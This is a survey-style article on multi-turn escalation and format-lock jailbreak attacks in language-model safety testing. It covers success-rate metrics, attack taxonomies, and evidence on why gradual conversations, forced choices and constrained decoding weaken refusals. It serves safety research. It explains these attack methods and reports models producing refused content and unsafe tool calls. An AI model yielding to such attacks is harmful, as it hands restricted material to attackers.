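# Multi-turn escalation and format-lock attacks in safety testing of language models

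## What are multi-turn escalation and format-lock attacks?

Multi-turn escalation and format-lock are two families of attack that safety testers use to try to get language models to produce material they were trained to refuse. In multi-turn escalation, a series of messages, each mild on its own, leads the model towards a request it would refuse if asked outright. A format-lock attack ties the harmful request to a required output format, such as a data record or a list of options, so that following the format competes with refusing. Testers report very different success rates for these attacks, sometimes for the same model, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they counted.

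### Refusal training and jailbreaks

A language model learns to predict text from a large body of writing, and some of what it learns could help a person do harm. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Choices Become Risks*, name the two usual methods: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answer people prefer. Refusal training is the part of this training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits a typical training answer into a short, formulaic statement of refusal and a rationale for it.

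Refusal training changes a model's behavior but can leave its knowledge largely intact. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) show this in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, using two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. When the questions were multiple choice, the models were about as accurate on those they tend to refuse in open-ended form as on those they never refuse.

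The training examples also cover a limited range of situations. Li, Han and colleagues, in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), note that refusal training often uses short conversations with a single user message. Chen and colleagues add that safety training and safety testing both concentrate on open-ended answers, where a refusal always fits naturally. Testers therefore try escalation, which uses several messages, and format-lock, which restricts the form of the answer. It is harder to tell whether this mismatch with training is the real reason the attacks work.

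A jailbreak is a way of asking that gets past refusal training. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *MultiBreak*. An attacker *A* turns a harmful intent *q* into an adversarial prompt *A(q)*, and the target model *V* replies with *V(A(q))*. A judge *J* takes the prompt and the reply and returns 1 if the reply violates the safety policy and 0 otherwise. In a multi-turn attack, *A(q)* is a sequence of messages.

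In the formula, the intent *q* is the harmful behaviour a test tries to elicit, which the tester holds fixed while varying the way of asking. *V* is the target model (Song and colleagues write "victim"), which may be a bare model or the deployed system around one. This difference can decide the result. *Crescendo* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) marks cases in its manual tests where the model produced the forbidden material but a separate filter then caught it, so the attack succeeded against the model but failed against the deployed system. The judge may be a person, a rule such as a search for refusal phrases, or another language model.

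### What a success rate counts

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of harmful goals for which an attack succeeds in the judge's eyes:

ASR = goals reached ÷ goals tried

The formula needs a rule for counting attempts. In one-shot ASR, each goal gets one attempt and one sampled reply. Best-of-*k* ASR counts a goal as reached if any of *k* attempts succeeds; papers also write this as ASR@*k* or "Top-1 of *k*". In a hypothetical test with ten goals, if attacks reach two goals on the first attempt and another four within the next four attempts, the same model has a one-shot ASR of 20% and a best-of-5 ASR of 60%.

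The denominator of ASR varies too. Song and colleagues compute ASR over prompts, and their benchmark has 10,389 prompts for 2,665 distinct harmful intents, or nearly four prompts per intent. If a model complies with only one of four wordings of the same intent, its ASR is 25% when computed over prompts, but 100% when computed over intents with success on any wording counted.

A test also sets the attacker's budget, meaning how many turns, retries, restarts and total messages it allows. Some tests limit time instead. Li and colleagues gave each human attacker up to 30 minutes per attempt at a goal and did not penalise the number of messages. Tests also differ in whether the attacker can react to the model's replies. In a scripted scenario, such as Song and colleagues', the tester fixes every user message in advance. In an adaptive scenario, such as Li and colleagues', a person or an attacker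 model reads the last reply before writing the next message.

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) conclude that jailbreak success depends on the threat model, the attempt budget, the evaluator and the defence setting. They found no single protocol that organisations apply consistently across leading models. An attack success rate (ASR) therefore describes a model under a particular test, and readers need to know the test conditions to interpret it.

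### The black-box setting

Most of these tests treat the target as a black box, meaning that the tester sends messages and sees only text replies. In the tests by Li and colleagues, attackers could not inspect the model's internals or the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, edit its earlier replies, or write the opening words of its answer. They could hold a conversation of any length within the time limit and choose among three values of temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. Chen and colleagues assume an even weaker attacker, who has no tools, automated search or second turn, and can only recast a harmful request as a structured task.

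Escalation and format-lock attacks need only about the same access as an ordinary user of a chat product. Some other attacks in the literature need the model's weights or gradients, which the makers of closed models do not share.

Constrained decoding is a stronger form of format demand, which developers encounter more often than chat users. Software blocks every next token (the word fragments in which a model writes) that would break a given grammar or schema. A model that is only instructed to fill in a form can write a refusal instead, but under constrained decoding it can refuse only if the grammar allows it. The results of a test that uses constrained decoding therefore depend partly on the grammar.

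### Path and form

A harmless example shows how the two attacks differ. Suppose a developer trains a model never to name the murderer in a certain detective novel, and a tester wants to get the name. The model refuses when the tester asks directly.

A tester who uses escalation asks about the setting and the characters, then about who had a motive, then about how a character mentioned in the reply spent the evening. The tester continues until the natural next answer reveals the secret. Each message, read alone, could come from a student writing an essay.

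A tester who uses format-lock can get the culprit's name in one message by asking for a library catalogue record of the novel, with fields for title, author, detective and culprit. The tester does not hide the goal, but the record has no field for declining to answer.

A multi-turn escalation builds up to a request over several turns. The model can refuse at any point, but it may not have an obvious reason to at any single turn. A format-lock attack instead restricts the form of the answer, so even if the model has a reason to refuse from the start, it can't do so without breaking the required format.

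The purest format-lock is the forced choice, which asks the model to pick from listed options, none of which is a refusal. In Chen and colleagues' version, every option is a harmful answer to a harmful question. They describe this as a shift from "Should I respond?" to "Which option best satisfies the question?" The attack only works if the options are plausible answers. Chen and colleagues contrast their items with an earlier set by Góral and others, in which models tended to refuse a small group of questions whose harmful options did not answer the question.

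Some multi-turn attacks do not escalate. Song and colleagues distinguish attacks that start innocently and steer towards the harmful goal from attacks that conceal malicious content across rounds of harmless dialogue. One method they cite breaks a harmful sentence into pieces and spreads them over several messages without escalating.

### Where the names come from

Gradual escalation is an established test largely because of Crescendo, an attack that Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan described in 2024 and published at USENIX Security in 2025. In a later article, Russinovich and Salem define it as a jailbreak that "begins with an innocuous question and gradually escalates toward the target task". They compare it to the foot-in-the-door technique from psychology, in which agreeing to a small request makes a person more likely to agree to a large one. They also automated the attack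 and released the tool in PyRIT, an open-source toolkit, so that other testers could run it. Li and colleagues had left Crescendo out of their 2024 comparison because no code was available yet, even though it was the closest match to their setting.

The name "format-lock" is much less widely used. Searches for it on the main preprint server and the open web found it only on the pages of Failure-First, a small project that tests AI systems for failures and also offers assessments to companies. Adrian Wedd writes in his profile on the project's site, *Adrian Wedd, Principal Researcher*, that he built the project. Failure-First defines the attack as one that constrains the format of the response instead of asking for the harmful content directly. In its account, role-play and appeals to authority are meant to convince the model that the content is acceptable, whereas a format-lock prompt makes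 the form the main task and the content secondary. The distinction and the name are useful, but the project's measurements are tentative. Failure-First's *The Format-Lock Paradox* (2026) calls for replication at scale, citing small samples and an unreliable grading model.

Format-lock attacks were in use before they had that name. *Jailbroken* (2023) included in its catalogue of attacks a demand that the model answer only in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Researchers have since studied the same family of attacks under other labels. Chen and colleagues use the term "task-structural alignment failure". *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) examines "schema formatting" in AI agents, which are models that can operate software tools, and reports a weaker internal refusal signal when tool descriptions are written as schemas than when they are written as plain text. Epifantsev and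 colleagues refer to multiple-choice format, and list four earlier studies in which it weakened or shifted models' safety behaviour.

Much of this work does not involve an attacker. Schemas are a routine part of software tools, and Epifantsev and colleagues used a standard benchmark whose questions each have one correct answer. These results are relevant to format-lock because they suggest that a required format can weaken refusal even when nobody designed it to, but they do not measure how often a deliberate attack would succeed.

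### How taxonomies place the two attacks

MultiBreak, which appeared in May 2026, is the largest collection that labels both multi-turn escalation and format-lock attacks. Song and colleagues drew up its attack categories with help from GPT-5, and these categories vary widely in size.

| Attack category in MultiBreak | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn escalation | 5,796 | 55.8% |
| Role and scene manipulation | 3,707 | 35.7% |
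| Output format and manipulation | 538 | 5.2% |
| Framing, authority and emotional pressure | 176 | 1.7% |
| Injection and mandates | 115 | 1.1% |
| Obfuscation and encoding | 34 | 0.3% |
| Logical exploits | 27 | 0.3% |

The rows add up to 10,393, four more than the total Song and colleagues state. The shares here use the sum of the rows, but the difference is too small to matter. The category with 538 items is broader than format-lock because it includes requests for a literary style, for a reply split into good and bad halves, and for warnings to be left out. It may also miss some format-lock attacks. Every item in MultiBreak is a conversation of two to six turns, so one that escalates and then ends with a format demand could be counted among the 5,796. The counts also don't measure how common each attack is outside the benchmark, since they depend on which prompts the benchmark's generators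 produced and its filters kept.

Li and colleagues sorted their human-written conversations, the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks set or MHJ, into seven tactics:

- Direct request: asking for the harmful thing outright.
- Echoing: asking the model to repeat, confirm or expand a harmful statement.
- Hidden intention streamline: a series of turns that seem harmless in isolation and eventually amount to a harmful request.
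- Injection: supplying a specific input to obtain a particular outcome in the reply.
- Obfuscation: burying harmful content in harmless symbols, questions, synonyms or data.
- Output format: asking for a particular style or format.
- Request framing: wrapping the request in a fictional, urgent or emotional context.

"Hidden intention streamline" is another name for escalation, and Li and colleagues compare it to Crescendo. "Output format" is again broader than format-lock, since a style request may leave the model plenty of room to refuse. *MAGIC* (2026), which trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other, lists "templated output format" and "structured response" separately.

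Such sorting can hide much about an attack, as the MHJ labels show. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a jailbreak can combine several tactics, but each attacker recorded only the dominant one. Their sample conversation has two user messages and is labeled "obfuscation" because the second disguises its wording with look-alike characters.

A tester can combine escalation and format-lock just as easily. The tester with the detective novel could chat about motives for five turns and then ask for the catalogue record. The title of the original Crescendo paper, *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, is itself a closing request for a form of output, though a loose one that any model could decline. The path of the conversation and the form of the requested output are separate features of a test and can vary independently.

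If a model complies after an escalating conversation that ends in a rigid schema, a tester cannot tell from the success rate alone whether the turns or the schema caused the compliance. To find out, the tester needs a matched pair, which is two test items with the same harmful goal that differ only in the feature under study. Epifantsev and colleagues come close by asking the same question with and without its answer options, though they had to reword some questions to make them stand alone. Chen and colleagues compare seven ways of presenting the same harmful intent, but they warn that their formats differ in structure, in how forceful the instructions are, and in how much elaboration they require.

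## How does escalation over several turns work?

A chat model does not answer a message on its own. It answers the message together with everything that came before it, and escalation works by shaping that earlier material. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks, write the reply at turn *t* as

*r*ₜ = *M*(*q*ₜ | *H*ₜ₋₁)

Here *M* is the target model, *q*ₜ is the tester's message at turn *t*, *r*ₜ is the reply, and *H*ₜ₋₁ is the history, meaning all the earlier messages and replies. (Song and colleagues used *q* for the harmful goal, which Zhang and colleagues call *x*.) After each reply, the history grows by one exchange:

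*H*ₜ = *H*ₜ₋₁ ∪ {(*q*ₜ, *r*ₜ)}

A model can refuse a message after one conversation history and answer the same message after another. The tester writes only the user's messages in that history, and the model writes the replies. An ordinary chat user mostly just adds to the history. A tester who works through a programming interface usually resends the whole history with every message, so they can also leave exchanges out.

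The judge may compare the goal *x* with either the latest reply or the whole history, and the choice can change the result. If a model provides the content the attacker wanted in four pieces over four turns, no single reply contains all of it, and a judge that reads only the last reply will record the attack as a failure.

### The parts of a test attacker

Zhang and colleagues break a test attacker into five parts:

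| Part | What it does | How it can change the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Sets the overall path, such as a framing or a sequence of topics | One path probes one weakness, while several paths give more chances |
| Message generation | Writes the actual messages along that path | A clumsy writer makes the target look safer than it is |
| Revision | Rewrites a message that failed, keeping its purpose | Adds further attempts at the same turn |
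| Judging | Scores replies against the goal | Sets the bar for success |
| Flow control | Goes on, retries, returns to an earlier turn or stops | Decides where the budget goes |

The measured success rate depends on all of these parts, so changing one can change the rate even when the target model stays the same. When Zhang and colleagues held budgets and judges fixed, message generation accounted for most of the remaining variation.

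Judging needs particular care because it produces the final count of successes, and in many attacks the score also affects how the attacker revises its messages and whether the conversation continues. A false success ends the conversation early, while a false failure triggers another attempt. Re-scoring the saved transcripts with a better judge corrects the count, but it can't show how the conversations would have gone if that judge had been used from the start.

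Zhang and colleagues classify message generation as offline or online, which roughly matches the division into scripted and adaptive scenarios, except that an offline attack can still revise a message that fails. Of the five published attacks they rebuilt, three work offline and two, including Crescendo, work online. Scripts make models easier to compare because every model gets the same messages, but a script can stop making sense partway through. For example, a message about "the second of those" is useless if the model's reply listed only one thing. Adaptive attackers avoid this problem but give each model a different test.

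Some tests also fix the model's earlier replies. *SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 4,053 dialogues in Chinese and English, uses prepared histories whose replies came from GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM. A target that would have refused at turn 2 still gets the prepared turn 2 reply in its history when it answers turn 3.

### One conversation, step by step

Take the detective novel again, with the culprit's name standing in for a harmful goal.

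At turn 1 the tester asks about the setting and the main characters. The reply lists six people, so *H*₁ contains their names. At turn 2 the tester asks which of them had quarrelled with the victim, and the reply names three. *H*₂ therefore contains a shortlist that the tester did not supply. At turn 3 the tester asks how the second of the three spent the evening, and the reply describes all but one hour of it. At turn 4 the tester asks what happened in that hour.

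A filter that checks only the fourth message finds a question about an hour, with no mention of a name, a book or a crime. The three earlier messages are ordinary questions about a novel. Even the fourth reply may look harmless in isolation if it says "he" and the name appears only earlier in the conversation.

*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 multi-turn attack methods, describes this problem in terms of observation scope. A safety check can cover one turn, one whole session or several linked sessions. The conversation about the novel needs a check of the whole session. Some attacks spread the goal over separate sessions, so even a full transcript of one session isn't enough. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) also argues that detectors must take in the dialogue history.

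Unlike the filter, the target model reads *H*₃ along with *q*₄, so it has all the information a session-level check would have. Spreading the intent across several messages is a good explanation of why a message filter misses the attack, but it doesn't by itself explain why the model complies.

### Training on single, explicit requests

One explanation is that refusal training teaches models to recognise a harmful request contained in a single message, and escalation never puts the whole request in one message. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, looked for this gap in two versions of a small model, the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct and one with extra "circuit breaker" training, which disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. That extra training used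 single-turn examples.

The developers of circuit breakers had reported an average success rate of 3.8% for single-turn attacks not used in the hardened model's training. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran automated Crescendo attacks for ten goals, with up to ten turns and ten backtracks per run. These succeeded in 54.2% of runs against the hardened model and 64.2% against the ordinary one.

The gap between 3.8% and 54.2% is only a rough guide, because the two figures come from different teams using different attacks and goals. The comparison within the Crescendo runs is cleaner, and there the extra training lowered the average success rate by about ten points. The effect varied by goal. One goal's success rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1%, while six of the ten changed by less than ten points. The plan was 20 runs per goal, but 20 runs can't produce a rate of 7.1%, so some runs must have been left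 out of the calculation.

Bullwinkel and colleagues then examined the model's internal states, the long lists of numbers it computes for each token, in five successful conversations. They trained a classifier on those states to tell harmful from benign single-turn examples, and it was more than 99% accurate on examples it had not seen. They applied it to the final, harmful reply in each conversation while varying how much of the history the model could read. With more history, the classifier labelled fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful, and the sharpest drop usually came when they added one earlier exchange. When they replaced the history with the harmful request stated outright, the share labelled harmful rose significantly, even though the reply was word for word the same.

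These results fit the idea that escalation keeps the model in a state associated with harmless talk, but they don't establish it. The attack succeeded in all five conversations, so there were no failures to compare them with. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that the classifier may respond to some other difference between its training examples and a Crescendo conversation. The hardened model's single-turn training clearly failed to carry over to conversations, but the experiment did not include a model trained on conversations, which would be needed to show that the training examples were the cause.

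### Earlier replies as precedent

Another explanation is that the model may treat its own earlier answers as a precedent, so that after answering three questions on a topic it is more likely to answer a fourth. Russinovich and Salem borrowed this idea, called foot-in-the-door, from psychology. In a small test on Llama-2 70b, with mild profanity as the goal, leaving out the opening question cut the model's compliance with the next one from 99.99% to 36.2%. But leaving out the question also removed the model's answer and the topic the question introduced, so the test can't isolate the effect of the model's own replies.

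*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) comes closer to a causal test. It uses conversations from one automated attack, keeping the final message fixed and editing only the history before it. Shuffling the exchanges, cutting the history short and inserting a refusal each lowered compliance. A refusal had the most effect when inserted late in the conversation or in place of the opening exchange. The history must therefore have affected the answer, at least for that attack.

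Carry-over between turns also occurs outside harmful requests. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) holds a question fixed and varies what the model did just before it. Llama-3.1-Instruct tended to refuse again after a refusal and to flatter the user again after flattery. The carry-over was much weaker for making up facts.

Precedent can also make a model less compliant. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) tested models on harmless office writing about whether to rehire someone. With no conversation history, five models wrote all 130 requested messages. After a conversation that had settled on the opposite decision, Claude wrote the requested message in only 2 of 15 runs. Models seem to continue the earlier pattern in a conversation, whether that is answering or declining.

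Crescendo backtracks after a refusal by removing the refused exchange from the history that the target reads. If one refusal makes the next more likely, an attacker who can delete refusals has an easier task than a person in a chat window who has to leave them there. A success rate from a test with backtracking may therefore overstate what that person could achieve, by an amount that depends on how strongly the model's earlier refusals affect its later ones.

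It is less clear whether the model must have written the replies itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues presented the history of each of the same five conversations as one long user message, so the model had no sign that it had written any of it. The classifier's results were nearly identical, and the attack generally still worked. When they instead blocked the influence of the earlier replies, the share of tokens labelled harmful rose in some conversations and changed much less in others. Earlier replies seem to matter here as text in the model's context, regardless of who wrote them, and a psychological explanation based on commitment adds little.

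Work outside safety also suggests that the content of earlier replies matters. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares conversations that keep the model's earlier replies with versions that leave them out, on 48 tasks for each of three models. In 34 cases the model succeeded only without its earlier replies, and in 5 it succeeded only with them. Mistral-7B tended to keep asking for more information at the last turn when its earlier replies were included, and answered when they were left out. This is the same kind of persistence, but on tasks where no one was trying to get around a refusal.

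### Gradual order or just more conversation?

Both explanations so far leave open whether the escalation itself matters, since any long conversation might weaken refusals. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues designed two experiments to separate the effect of gradual escalation from that of conversation length.

In one, they compared a foot-in-the-door attack with an attacker who simply repeated the refused request in slightly different words, for a conversation of comparable length. Escalation succeeded far more often on all four target models:

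- Llama-3: 96%, against 37% for repetition.
- DeepSeek-V3: 82%, against 45%.
- GPT-4o: 71%, against 18%.
- Llama-3.3-70B: 44%, against 9%.

Some of the gap between gradual escalation and repeating a refused request may come from the repeated refusals and not from any benefit of gradual order. An attacker who keeps repeating a refused request fills the history with refusals, and the experiments on precedent suggest that this alone makes further refusals more likely. Separating the two effects requires extra conditions like those in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies the opposite tactic of asking for something large before something small. It tests the same small request after a refused larger one, after a refusal on an unrelated topic, after a harmless question, and with nothing before it.

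The other experiment by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues avoids this problem. It places auxiliary questions, graded by how harmful they are, before a final harmful question. It keeps the number of turns the same and changes only the choice or order of the auxiliary questions.

| Target model | Rising order | Mild questions only | Mixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13b | 100% | 100% | 28% |
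| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

Rising order never does worse than the alternatives. But on five of the seven models, mild questions with no escalation come within ten points of it, and on both Vicuna models they do just as well. Every rate is a multiple of 2%, which suggests about 50 goals per model, so ten points would be only five goals. Escalation helps most clearly on Llama-3, where rising order beats mild questions by 36 points and mixed order by 34. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues are suitably cautious, concluding only that the results are consistent with gradual organisation contributing something beyond the volume of context. How much it contributes seems to depend heavily on the model.

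### When safety scores start to fall

If conversation history gradually makes a model less cautious, its replies should get less safe as a conversation goes on, and Cao and colleagues report this pattern. Human annotators wrote the user messages for the dialogues in their benchmark, SafeDialBench, which run from 3 to 10 turns and use seven kinds of attack. A judge model scored the target's reply at each turn from 1 to 10 on three abilities: identifying a risk, handling it, and staying consistent under pressure. Scores fluctuated over the first three turns and fell markedly after turn 4, most of all in the categories labeled ethics (self-harm and abuse) and aggression.

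That result covers only one of the seven attacks, the "fallacy attack", which builds a false argument for the model to accept. The judge was GPT-3.5 Turbo. The full benchmark tested 19 models, from ChatGLM3-6B to GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, all now several generations old. Cao and colleagues break down the turn-by-turn pattern by safety category, not by model, so it doesn't show whether the better models resist for more turns.

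The pattern is also only a correlation between turn number and score. The annotators steered each dialogue towards its harmful point, so later messages differ from earlier ones in content as well as position. A drop after turn 4 might mean that the first four turns had weakened the model's resistance, or just that the annotators tended to put the hard question at turn 5. To tell these apart, a tester would have to ask the same hard question at different points in otherwise similar conversations. Later turns also come only from the longer dialogues, which may differ from the short ones in other ways. Song and colleagues also found that success rose with the number of turns, but their groups of longer and shorter conversations had different goals.

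Cao and colleagues suggest two mechanisms. "Attention decay" means that safety-relevant material influences the model less as the conversation gets longer, and "coherence pressure" is the model's tendency to favor a smooth continuation over safety rules. Both are plausible but remain conjectures here, because a falling score doesn't show which mechanism, if any, caused it.

The benchmark's overall scores also need careful interpretation because each dialogue takes the score of its worst turn, and longer dialogues have more chances to contain a bad one. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of failing at each turn, independently of the others. Its chance of failing at least once in *T* turns is 1 − 0.95ᵀ, or about 14% for 3 turns and 40% for 10. The longer dialogues fail almost three times as often, even though the chance of failure at each turn stays the same. This affects any comparison between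 short and long dialogues that uses the worst turn, but not the turn-by-turn scores.

### What happens inside the model

In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) asked whether a model's internal representation of harm fades during an attack. They ran three automated attacks (Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming) on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. GPT-4o was the attacker, with 20 attempts per goal and at most ten turns per attempt.

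Their method looks for a direction in the model's internal states that separates harmful from benign inputs. With *h* as the state at a chosen token, the direction is a difference of averages:

*v* = mean(*h* for harmful inputs) − mean(*h* for benign inputs)

They built their directions from 100 harmful goals, each paired with a benign goal on the same topic so that the topic would largely cancel out. They then tested the directions on 50 harmful and 50 benign goals from another dataset. A conversation scores higher the further its state lies along *v*. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores above a randomly chosen benign one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

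Husieva and Alvarez found that harmful and benign conversations became easier to tell apart as the attacks went on, most clearly with Crescendo and ActorAttack. Separation was best when the model had the full conversation, and generally got worse when they removed the history or merged the conversation into one user message. They also built a direction from the difference between successful and failed attacks, as a stand-in for refusal, and it aligned only weakly with the direction for harmfulness. They interpret this to mean that the harm becomes more and more distinct in the model's states but is only loosely connected to whether the model refuses, so the attacks don't succeed by hiding it.

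This seems to contradict Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose classifier labelled fewer tokens as harmful as the history grew, but the two studies measured different things. Bullwinkel and colleagues applied a classifier trained on single-turn examples to the model's final reply. Husieva and Alvarez examined the model's states at the end of the attacker's message, and got their clearest results from directions built on multi-turn attacks. A conversation could easily look benign by the standards of single requests and still differ clearly from a harmless conversation. If so, a model might contain the information it needs to refuse but have been trained to refuse in response to a different signal.

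Simpler explanations are also possible. Husieva and Alvarez note that later messages may just be more explicit, which would make the conversations easier to separate even if the model handled them no differently. The directions for multi-turn attacks were also built by comparing attack conversations with ordinary dialogues, so they may partly reflect an attack's style. Consistent with this, directions built from different attacks had only low to moderate similarity to one another, and a direction usually worked best on the attack it came from. All three models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Husieva and Alvarez call their analysis correlational and propose follow-up experiments that alter the internal states directly and check whether the model's answer changes.

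## How does a required output format change what a model will do?

A format-lock attack works through the form of the reply, so it needs no conversation history. The required form may range from a request to answer in a table to software that makes some replies impossible to write. People call all of these "structured output", even though the model can decline in some cases and not in others.

### Three strengths of constraint

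The loosest constraint is a format requested in the prompt. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) describes a harmless test that added one clause to an ordinary question, asking for the answer as JSON, XML, YAML, CSV or text in square brackets. No software enforced the format. A model can follow such a request, ignore it and reply in prose, or decline inside the format, such as by writing "I'd rather not say" in the answer field.

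A forced choice restricts the model more, because none of the listed answers is a refusal. If a tester asks which of four characters committed the murder in the detective novel, the model can keep the secret only by disobeying the instruction and writing something that isn't on the list. Some models nearly always do this.

Constrained decoding removes that possibility. At each step a language model gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score *z*ᵢ, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, give the standard formula, in which *T* is the temperature and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary:

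*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The decoding software compares the text so far with the grammar and works out the set *A* of tokens that may come next. It sets the logit of every other token to minus infinity, which makes exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) zero. The new probabilities are

*q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ ÷ Σⱼ∈*A* *p*ⱼ if *i* is in *A*, and *q*ᵢ = 0 if it is not.

The software sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, which keeps the permitted tokens in the same proportions to one another.

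Suppose the model has learned not to spoil the novel, and a tester asks whether the culprit is related to the victim. The grammar permits exactly two outputs, "Yes" and "No". With invented numbers, and treating each word as one token, the first step might look like this:

| Next word | Without the grammar | With the grammar |
|---|---|---|
| "I", as in "I can't say" | 0.90 | 0 |
| "Yes" | 0.06 | 0.67 |
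| "No" | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Anything else | 0.01 | 0 |

A model that had a 90% chance of declining answers "Yes" two times in three once the grammar permits only "Yes" and "No". The output doesn't reveal the 90%, since a model that gave "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.3 would behave the same way. Any refusal rate measured here is zero because the grammar doesn't permit refusals. Adding a third permitted word, "Decline", would make refusal possible, but the 0.90 would not simply move to it, because the model had put that probability on a different token.

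*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) defines *L*(*x*) as the set of all token sequences that have the structure required for input *x*. Constrained decoding can only produce members of *L*(*x*), so a model can refuse only if some member of *L*(*x*) reads as a refusal. The yes-or-no grammar allows only two sequences, and neither reads as a refusal. A schema with a free-text field allows a vast number, including many in which the field contains an apology.

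According to *ExtractBench* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer a mode that compiles a developer's schema into a grammar and limits which tokens the model can generate at each step, though each supports only part of the JSON Schema standard. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) reports that the strictness of enforcement varies between vendors, and even between versions of one vendor's product. A tester who uses this mode may therefore not know exactly which replies it blocks.

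Requesting a format and enforcing it can have different effects, even on harmless tasks. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test on 200 school-level maths problems that compared free answers, answers requested as JSON, and answers forced into JSON by a grammar. The request alone changed accuracy little or improved it. Enforcement lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. A request can still affect answers in other ways, since the appended clause made them less varied in the 44-model test. Neither experiment measured refusal, but a safety test that mixed requested and enforced formats would average the effects of two different treatments.

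Developers with access to the programming interface can often supply their own grammar, which chat users normally can't do. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that attackers with this control succeeded at high rates against several leading models.

### Two accounts of why a format weakens refusal

When only instructions impose a format or a choice, the model can still refuse, but it often doesn't. The usual explanation is that training rewards two behaviors that conflict when a harmful request comes with a strict format. Developers reward a model for producing exactly the format a user asked for, because other software often has to read the result, and they separately reward it for declining harmful requests.

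*Jailbroken* introduced the general idea in 2023 under the name competing objectives. A safety-trained model has learned to predict text, follow instructions and avoid certain behaviour, and a prompt can force it to choose between a forbidden answer and one that the rest of its training heavily penalises. In a supporting experiment close to format-lock, an instruction that ruled out the usual wording of a refusal led GPT-4 to answer requests it would otherwise decline. When the rules were reversed to invite an apology, no request in the set produced forbidden material. The effect therefore depended on the content of the rules and not just their presence.

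*Jailbroken* classifies unusual output formats such as JSON as a case of mismatched generalization. According to the paper, a model learns many skills that its safety training doesn't cover, and when a request uses one of them, the model responds "without safety considerations".

The two explanations overlap but lead to different predictions. If objectives compete, the tendency to refuse is present but the format demand outweighs it, so a more insistent demand should produce more compliance. If safety training never covered the format, the tendency to refuse is weak from the start, and insistence should make less difference. Retraining on refusals in the required format should help in either case, so an improvement after retraining wouldn't show which explanation is right.

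Failure-First argues for a strong version of the competition account, in which developers optimise heavily for structured output because businesses need it to be reliable, and instruction-following "consistently" overrides safety training when the two conflict. If so, format-lock should keep working as models improve, because the skill it exploits improves too. The project's evidence for this is much weaker than its wording suggests.

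### Refusals that do not carry over to tool calls

Tool calls offer a way to compare the accounts, because researchers have both counted failures and examined the models' internals. A tool call is a structured record that names a function and its inputs, and other software then runs the function. The model can use this format but doesn't have to, so the constraint is milder than in a format-lock attack.

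For *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. The prompts come in groups of three: a plain chat request, the same request with tools available, and a version with tools and added pressure. The researchers used fixed rules to check each tool call for forbidden actions, such as requesting protected records or leaving an authorisation field empty. The table gives each model's results on 384 harmful requests without added pressure.

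| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, all requests | Unsafe call, requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 17% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% |

The last column, which Gupta and colleagues emphasise, can overstate the effect of the format. In that column, between 10% and 52% of the requests refused in chat led to an unsafe call. But a model that refuses each harmful request with a probability of 75% in any setting would answer a quarter of the requests it had refused once if it received them again in the same format.

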